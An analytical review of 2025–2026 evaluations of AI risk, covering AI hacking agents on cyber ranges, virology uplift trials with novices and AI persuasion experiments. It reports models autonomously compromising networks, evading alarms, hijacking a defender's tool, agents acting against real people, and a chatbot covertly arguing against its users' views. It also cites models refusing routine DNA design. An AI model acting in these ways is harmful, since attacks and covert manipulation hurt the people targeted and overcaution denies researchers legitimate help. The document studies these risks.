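Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still beat the older one on The Last Ones by at least this margin about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The Decoder reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all of The Last Ones, so the range was no longer very useful for comparing the strongest models.

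### How far AISI's conclusion reaches

AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. Each qualification matches a condition of the test. The network was small, it contained deliberate weaknesses, and the model started inside. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI says it therefore cannot be sure that the model could attack well-defended systems.

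This lower bound is stated with its conditions, which is rare, and it holds up well except where it generalizes from a single network to "systems". Ten attempts at the same network show how much a model's performance varies between runs, but not between networks. AISI had some evidence of variation between networks, because the April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of that range, not in the industrial ones. On the April evidence, the model could take over some small, undefended networks but not others.

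The same evidence also understates the model's capability. Its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed, and AISI expects it would have got further with more. A month later, the newer version completed Cooling Tower as well.

### What a lockout would change

When an attempt fails on The Last Ones, the attacker loses only time and money. In a real company, a failed attempt may also alert defenders.

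Suppose that a model's true success rate is 30%, that its attempts are independent, and that the attacker can make ten of them. If nobody interferes, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Now suppose that half of the failed attempts lead the company to shut the attacker out for good. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of success, a 35% chance of ending in a lockout and a 35% chance of leaving the attacker free to try again. The chance of ever succeeding is

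0.3 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.35² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 46%

Allowing more than ten attempts adds almost nothing, because by then the attacker has nearly always either succeeded or lost access.

This calculation assumes that defenders react only to failed attempts. A good security team would also interrupt some attempts that would have succeeded. If the team stops half of all attempts, regardless of whether they would have succeeded, and permanently locks the attacker out each time, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or 23%.

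The calculation also assumes a single target, but a criminal gang may be content with any victim. The last column of the table gives the result for an attacker who tries ten similar companies that do not warn each other.

| What defenders do | One chosen company | At least one of ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, for ten attempts at each | 97% | almost 100% |
| Lock the attacker out after half of the failures | 46% | 99.8% |
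| Stop half of all attempts and lock the attacker out | 23% | 93% |

Defenders who more than halve the danger to any one company therefore reduce the number of victims, but they do little to stop the gang from finding at least one.

The 30% success rate is uncertain. By the method applied to Heelan's runs of o3, 3 successes in 10 attempts support only a rate of at least about 9%. At 9%, the chance of success against one company is about 60% without interference and 16% if half of the failures lead to a lockout. The lockout rate of one half is an assumption, and AISI's range could not be used to estimate it because there were no defenders to lock the attacker out.

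### Experiments with defenders and alarms

A few experiments have since added defences. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set attacking agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 against AI defenders on two simulated networks. Many of the group work at Alias Robotics, a security company that develops such agents. The defender had 30 minutes to change passwords and tighten settings before the attack began. After that, it watched the logs and could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services. The attacker broke into the office network in all ten runs, but all ten runs on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

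The second result may not be due to the defender, because the two networks were already very different. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an unopposed attacker needed about 4 hours to take over the office network and about 48 hours to take over the military one. The new runs lasted about 6 hours, so the attacker might have failed on the military network even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers there had run out of workable routes and were repeating the same scans well before the end. Only undefended runs of the same length could show whether the defender made the difference. Their earlier experiments did compare defended and undefended networks, and found that AI defenders lowered attackers' success rates by 0 to 55%.

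Defensive tools can also help the attacker. In eight of the ten office runs, the attacking agent took over Velociraptor, the program the defender used to manage the company's machines, and sent its own commands through it. An undefended range lacks both this route and the obstacles that defenses create, so adding security software would not always make a simulated attack harder.

In the summer of 2026, AISI let several models search for weaknesses in a more realistic target, a copy of its own cloud research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a simulated attacker who starts with an ordinary researcher's access and tries to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step way to do this for under £150. AISI had not planted this weakness or known about it.

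The copy had the same alarms as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced one caught some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials. Those alerts could give defenders a chance to respond, but the exercise did not measure whether anyone would have done so in time.

Avoiding alarms is a separate skill, and it may be improving more slowly than the others. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on short network attack tasks rose from 94% to 100%, while the rate on evasion tasks went from 51% to 52%. The evasion figures rest on a small number of tasks, since the whole set has only 22 in three categories. But GPT-6 Astra failed every attempt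 at two tasks, and both must have been evasion tasks, because it scored 100% in the other two categories. Irregular also reports that the model had no success against fully hardened targets. A range with no penalty for alerts would not reveal the model's weakness at evasion.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has automated security controls and no planted route.

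AISI published the first results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to completing The Last Ones, failed every time.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that success on a weakly defended network need not carry over to a better protected one. It failed on Zero Energy at the budget AISI gave it, so its score on The Last Ones was not a lower bound on its success against networks in general. AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped. The two newer models' results removed much of the doubt about what AI in general can do. Twelve successes in 12 attempts support a success rate of at least 78% on this network. AISI reports that the models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which it had not seen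 in its ranges before.

The result is still limited because no security team was watching the network or responding to alerts, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold. The results are therefore good evidence about what happens after a break-in but weak evidence about the break-in itself. AISI plans to test the two separately in its next version. For this test, AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show the models' ability, not what an ordinary user could get from them.

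The models had no internet access, which put them at a disadvantage to most real attackers. AISI had already tightened its internet controls after agents in an earlier hacking test acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) discusses that incident. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. Its size could have made the attack easier or harder, since a larger network has more ways in but takes longer to search. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for a network like this one, but the success rate could be lower than AISI measured if a security team were defending the network.

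The earlier lockout example matters less at such high success rates, because there are hardly any failures to alert anyone. The model's speed is important, because defenders have less time to notice a faster attack before it finishes. The median successful attempt took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out. A 42.6-hour attack would have an 11% chance of finishing, a 15.4-hour attack a 45% chance, and the fastest run a 76% chance. The newer model would get past this team about four times as often as the older one, even though the two look equally successful on the undefended range.

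In that example, every hour is equally risky. But a faster agent may make more noise per hour, which would narrow the gap, and an agent that knew someone was watching might work more slowly. Neither has been an issue on AISI's ranges so far.

### RAND's challenges, with chatbots and with agents

AISI uses its ranges to test a model on its own. RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI lets people without hacking skills do what they could not do before. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares two rounds of tests on the same capture-the-flag challenges.

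In the first round, novices and more technical people, some with a background in security, had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. AI help made no statistically significant difference to their results, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. In the second round, the researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

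The change between the rounds is striking, but the second round had no novice participants. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same. This is plausible, since the prompts required no expertise, but a novice might not recognise a stalled process or know which system to attack. In one case, a model built on progress that a different model had left in the target system. Real attackers can also build on an earlier break-in if the company has only partly cleaned up after it.

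The first round matters as much as the second for estimating added risk. It showed that people rarely solved the harder challenges even with a chatbot, which suggests a low baseline. If novices with agents can solve them, the uplift on those tasks is large. On a real system, however, the baseline includes ready-made attack tools, and the success rate with the model depends on the defence. The RAND targets were passive. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but acknowledge that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. They add that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test of attack alone cannot measure.

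### Attacks outside the tests

By the time AISI published the Zero Energy results, real attackers were already using AI agents. On 24 November, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent software developed for security testing. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

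The NCSC found that these agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and a typical attacker could already get everything the tools offered. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

This evidence fits AISI's April conclusion well. It shows that agents help attackers against real systems with weak security, which a simulation alone could not establish. It also suggests that much of the added risk comes from the number of attacks, which no cyber range measures.

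The NCSC's account is much weaker evidence that agents complete long attacks on their own in real networks. It gives no success rate and does not separate the agents' work from that of the people using them. Many attackers used cheap open models, or stronger models through resellers who had obtained access illegally. In AISI's tests in July, the best open model it tried, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, well short of the end. Open models have improved since, but some of the recent attackers probably used models that could not complete The Last Ones. If so, a model can contribute to real harm without being able to complete it.

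The agency also said that the agents' activity is noisy and so easy to detect for now. That supports the worry about ranges that don't penalize alerts, because a noisy attack does as well there as a quiet one. But the NCSC mostly learns of attacks that someone has noticed. If some agents were operating quietly, its reports would underrepresent them and make the typical AI-assisted attack look noisier than it is.

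The evidence of a rise is recent. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 22 September 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 3 November 2026) still reported no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The NCSC described the marked rise three weeks later. Incident reports take time to arrive, and attacks through old weaknesses can rise while new ones are little exploited. Either way, the lack of visible attacks in September was poor evidence that the tests had exaggerated the models' abilities.

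Earlier events support the same conclusion. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. In late 2025, months before any model completed The Last Ones, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used a model to run most of a spying campaign. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* counts roughly 30 target organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Those attackers did not need a model that could finish a 32-step attack unaided. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy report, describes intrusions in which AI does much of the work and people intervene only at critical decisions. Models get no such help on AISI's ranges.

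## Virology test scores and a laboratory trial with novices

An attacker can run a hacking agent's output directly on a computer, but in biology a person usually has to carry out the model's advice by hand, so a test of the advice covers only part of the work. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, researchers gave models of the same generation to people with almost no laboratory experience and found no significant gain in the work these novices completed.

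### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 94% figure comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical problems in virology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, in which each question offers four to ten statements and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. A random guess would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. The experts averaged about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and permission to consult anything except language models and colleagues. A model can therefore beat nearly all of them and still get many questions wrong.

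The result is good evidence that o3 could answer such questions better than most specialists working alone under a time limit. In practice, a virologist can also ask a colleague, look at the sample again and try something else the next day.

The test also leaves out most of what a beginner would find hard. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write these questions in technical language. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and recognise when the advice is bad. The test involves no manual work, and no question depends on weeks of earlier steps having gone well.

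### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether models help novices with such work. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or were brief. Luca Righetti, who had called for such a trial in 2024, was one of the two senior authors. Most of the other authors work at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language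 models before learning which group they were in.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers set five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and chose materials that could not cause disease. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

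Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial team, gives 16 of 17). A group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at its later stages, so the 22 results are not independent evidence. A fuller analysis estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

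Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32. It was above 1 even though slightly fewer people with models finished the sequence, because the calculation also used results from the other tasks. A modest benefit is the best guess, but the analysis does not establish one, because the intervals for both estimates include no benefit and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

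### Larger gains on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with and without models from the same period. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Another 47, with scientific and programming backgrounds, typically did one longer task each, either with models or without.

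Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.5, still far larger than any effect in the laboratory trial.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Questions on human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
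| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| All three core tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The computer study also has weaknesses. Only ten people produced the multiple-choice results, and they knew when they were expected to do better. A few found questions from two of the public tests online. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had at most half an hour per question, while the novices had ample time. These weaknesses probably don't explain the fivefold difference on the VCT.

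The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. A novice can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by copying the model's answer, and novices would often have scored higher if they had done only that. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. In the laboratory, a novice still has to carry out even perfect advice, and one mistake can spoil days of work.

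How much a model helps also depends on what people can find without it. Web searches rarely led novices to the right answers on the VCT, so the models had much room to help. But 55% of Hong and colleagues' internet group managed to grow cells, many of them with help from YouTube, so even a perfect assistant could have raised the success rate by a factor of only 1.8. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and the novices with models did no better than the rest (53% against 58%). This result is consistent with models helping less when people already have the information they need, but it is weak evidence because an error in the instructions also affected the task.

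Much better advice can therefore produce a difference in completed work that is easy to miss. Suppose that novices find the right advice 50% of the time without a model and 90% with one, and that they successfully carry out good advice 15% of the time. Their success rate would rise from 7.5% to 13.5%. In groups the size of Hong and colleagues', about six people would succeed without the model and ten with it, which is not a statistically significant difference.

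### Benefits the trial could have missed

The trial's main weakness is that only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. With five finishers in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 finishers out of 77, or 17%, for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

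With only nine finishers, the trial is weak evidence against models doubling the completion rate but strong evidence against a fivefold increase. If models make no difference, each finisher is about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four of the nine come from the group with models is about 25%. If models double the completion rate, two thirds of finishers should come from that group, and the chance of exactly four is 10%. The result is thus only about two and a half times as likely under no benefit as under a doubling, so someone who had considered the two equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of nearly 30%. If models made people five times as likely to finish, the chance of this result would be below 1%.

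This applies only to the conditions of the trial, which were easier than those of a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and its supplies, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately, so finishing the core tasks does not show that someone could complete a whole project alone. But participants also worked under restrictions that a determined attacker would not accept. They had only eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions and could not ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum.

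The trial also measured how often novices succeed without a model, which provides the baseline that the added-risk formula requires and most capability evaluations lack. In the internet-only group, five novices completed the core tasks. Before the trial, experts had disagreed widely about whether novices could do this.

### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome before the results were known. They were 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete the core tasks. It leaves out the biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the other two groups.

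| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual completion rates, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how hard it is at first. But going by their two median forecasts, models would raise the completion rate by a third, which happens to match the later pooled estimate for the core tasks. Going by the superforecasters' medians, models would double it. Knowing the field may have helped the virologists judge how much advice would help, even though they misjudged how well beginners would do.

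Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

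A small revision makes sense, both because so few people finished and because laboratory skill is only one of the steps between a model and an outbreak. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models finished, compared with 5% of those without. That fivefold benefit raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Accidents, trained attackers and states contribute to that risk whether or not novices get better at laboratory work.

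The forecasters expected slow progress after the trial. They predicted that if it were repeated, 7% of people with access to models would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than most forecasters expected, so these predictions may be too low as well.

### Poor advice and inexperienced users

The trial measured what models and inexperienced users achieved together, so the models could have been capable of more than the results showed. Participants sent an average of 23 requests a day, but some hardly used the models. About 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask why an experiment looks wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without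 them became more convinced that models would have helped.

More practice might not have solved the problem, though. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That comparison is weak, because people who are struggling may also ask more questions, but it does not support the idea that participants used the models too little.

Many people had expected the main obstacle to be tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from doing laboratory work and is hard to put into words. The transcripts suggest that bad advice from the models was another obstacle. Hong and colleagues found that models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with access to models placed their first orders sooner but were no quicker to order the right things. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November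 2026) reported on a reanalysis of the transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The reanalysis confirmed that the models had often given incorrect advice and found that models from 2026 did better.

This makes the trial less reassuring about current models than about the ones it tested. Better models would have changed little if poor lab technique had been the only obstacle, but if wrong advice caused many of the failures, more accurate models would prevent some of them. The number is uncertain, because a participant who avoided one error might have failed at the next step anyway.

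A lack of tacit knowledge may also be a weaker barrier than people assumed. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet most participants managed it, with or without models. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, since the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills.

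### Novices and experts

The trial tested one threat model, in which an untrained person uses AI to do laboratory work. Some biosecurity researchers consider novices the wrong group to watch. Trained people can ask a model precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, so they will probably benefit from a new ability before novices do. If a company waits for novices to succeed in a trial, experts may already have had the same help for years. The best-known attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a senior American biodefence researcher.

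The argument for watching novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would attempt an attack given the means, a country of 300 million has about 300 such people. If 200,000 people there have doctorates in biology and are equally inclined to attack, the expected number among them is 0.2. An attacker with a doctorate would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose equal danger. That is quite possible while novices almost never succeed, but it would not be if models raised their success rate to even a few percent.

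People between these two groups have some training but lack one or two particular skills, which a model might supply. The trial provides little evidence about them. METR expects studies of experts to be much harder to run, because there are fewer experts to recruit and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

### A laboratory robot

People who lack manual skill may also be able to have a machine do the work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three biology tasks that require software. One task was to write a program for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. Nine biologists with doctorates or similar experience averaged 20% on this task, while two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 100% in every run.

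The human score is probably too low. The biologists had to solve every problem by writing code, which is not how many of them normally work, and some lost marks through programming mistakes. They had up to five hours and were paid $200 for a reasonable effort, whatever their score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experts using their usual tools might have done better.

The group then tried the robot task in a real laboratory, which few tests of this kind do. Programs written by o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. By the method used for Heelan's runs of o3, this result supports a success rate of at least 37% under those conditions. The model did better than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suspect that this was because it did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulation. In the laboratory, a person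 tried to run each program and sent back any error messages, and the model then corrected its mistakes.

Here, a computer test underestimated practical performance. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could use o4-mini too, and many failed to assemble DNA. The comparison is loose, because the robot experiment started from a commercial kit and its instructions, while the novices had to work out what they needed. But it shows that a model of that generation could contribute more when software and a robot replaced a novice.

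The robot experiment did not measure uplift, because it had no novices and no comparison group, and a person prepared the equipment and told the model where everything was. Automation has since gone further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run them. People still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the demonstrations do not establish that a novice could do dangerous work this way. They do suggest that, as long as someone else maintains the machines, the person requesting an experiment may need less and less of the skill that Hong and colleagues' participants lacked.

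### Expert scores and unexplained reassurance

No trial results existed when companies had to decide whether to release these models. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests, but judged that they fell just short of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area, and reported its results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4. Critics complained that the companies did not explain how they got from high scores to reassuring conclusions, or what result would have changed their minds.

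Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that the companies may have been right about novices, since models of that period made no large difference to what novices could complete. But the companies could not have learned this from the scores they published, because an expert-level score is compatible with a large benefit to novices, as on the VCT, and with a small one, as in the laboratory. If a company does not explain why a high score is acceptable, outsiders also cannot tell whether its reasoning still holds for its next model.

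One remedy is to set the standard beforehand. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, defines who counts as a non-expert, what an attack plan must cover and what counts as a material improvement over public tools. The researchers then had non-experts write plans with and without a model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which were which. Graders sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

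A model can give expert-level instructions without providing real uplift, even in written planning, because people can sometimes write a good plan without it. The study does not show what would happen if someone tried to carry out a plan. But readers can check its conclusion against a stated rule, which they could not do with the companies' 2025 reports.

### Safeguards before the evidence is complete

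Trials take too long to guide each model release. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR's account, which was written by one of the trial's authors. Companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were already out of date.

METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies can repeat for every model. It also argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The filters that block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, and a company that started only after an alarming result would have to delay its model or release it without filters. Using the filters early also gives developers time to find weaknesses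 and block fewer legitimate questions.

One can accept this argument without believing that current models are dangerous. If the annual risk of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people rose by 0.1 percentage points, expected deaths would rise by 100 a year, and no trial of this size could detect a change that small. Several companies reasoned similarly when they added safeguards in 2025.

Safeguards also have drawbacks, and early ones may achieve little. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of having trouble getting past the safeguards. Some may have met refusals without mentioning them, but the figure does not suggest that the safeguards were much of an obstacle. By 2026 some models were stricter. In ABC-Bench, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models refused every attempt at the most sensitive task. Three Claude models also refused more than half the time when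 asked to design pieces of DNA, a routine job in many laboratories, so researchers with harmless purposes would lose help too.

METR's schedule of regular trials depends on being able to correct mistakes. If a trial shows that a company's safeguards are too weak, the company can tighten them for a model that runs on its own servers, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. It cannot do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Two of the eight models in ABC-Bench, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, were open-weight. Both outscored the average expert on all three tasks, and neither refused much.

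## Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

A test of biological advice leaves out the manual work needed to act on the advice, but persuasion by text involves no such work, so a test conversation can look almost exactly like a real one. However, participants in an experiment have agreed to take part for money, while a voter can ignore the message. Two experiments from 2026 suggest how much this difference matters. In one, AI models out-persuaded elite debaters and professional canvassers. In the other, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks and hardly changed those views.

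### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, released June 2026 and since revised) compared how persuasive leading models and several groups of people were. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers measured each effect against a chat about a non-political topic.

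All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
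|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The models' advantage seems to come from writing more text, faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and were almost instant, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Campaigns may also choose to keep their chatbots' messages short. According to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, the campaign texting company Convos has chatbots start a conversation with a sentence, an introduction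 and a question, and its chief executive says the era of the long political text is over.

A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the neutral chat, the model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise (11.3 to 18.1). The study's headline ratio of more than three to one is less precise, because the canvassers' effect could have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

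### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

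Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect was therefore 21 times as large in percentage points but about 11 times as large in standard deviations.

Chance cannot explain a gap this large, but it could explain the whole covert effect. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two groups would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations. The covert effect could then be zero, or as high as 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the open conversation's effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that range.

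Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy. However, their average covers everyone in the covert group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If the topic came up for only one person in ten, and those people changed their minds as much as people in the open conversation did, the average would be 0.036, almost exactly the observed effect. If it came up for everyone, covert argument is very weak. A chatbot that steers users towards the topic instead of waiting for it could therefore have a larger effect in the first case than in the second.

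### Why the effects differed so much

The covert and open conditions differed in how much attention people gave the subject, how much argument they read, whether the attempt to persuade was open, and how long before the final survey they read the arguments. Because all four changed together, the eight-week experiment cannot separate their effects. Other studies give a rough idea of how much some of these differences matter.

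Hackenburg and colleagues varied the amount of argument directly by holding the models to human length and speed. This cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the persuasive effect by about 30%. Less argument would therefore explain a tenfold gap only if the covert chatbot made very few claims.

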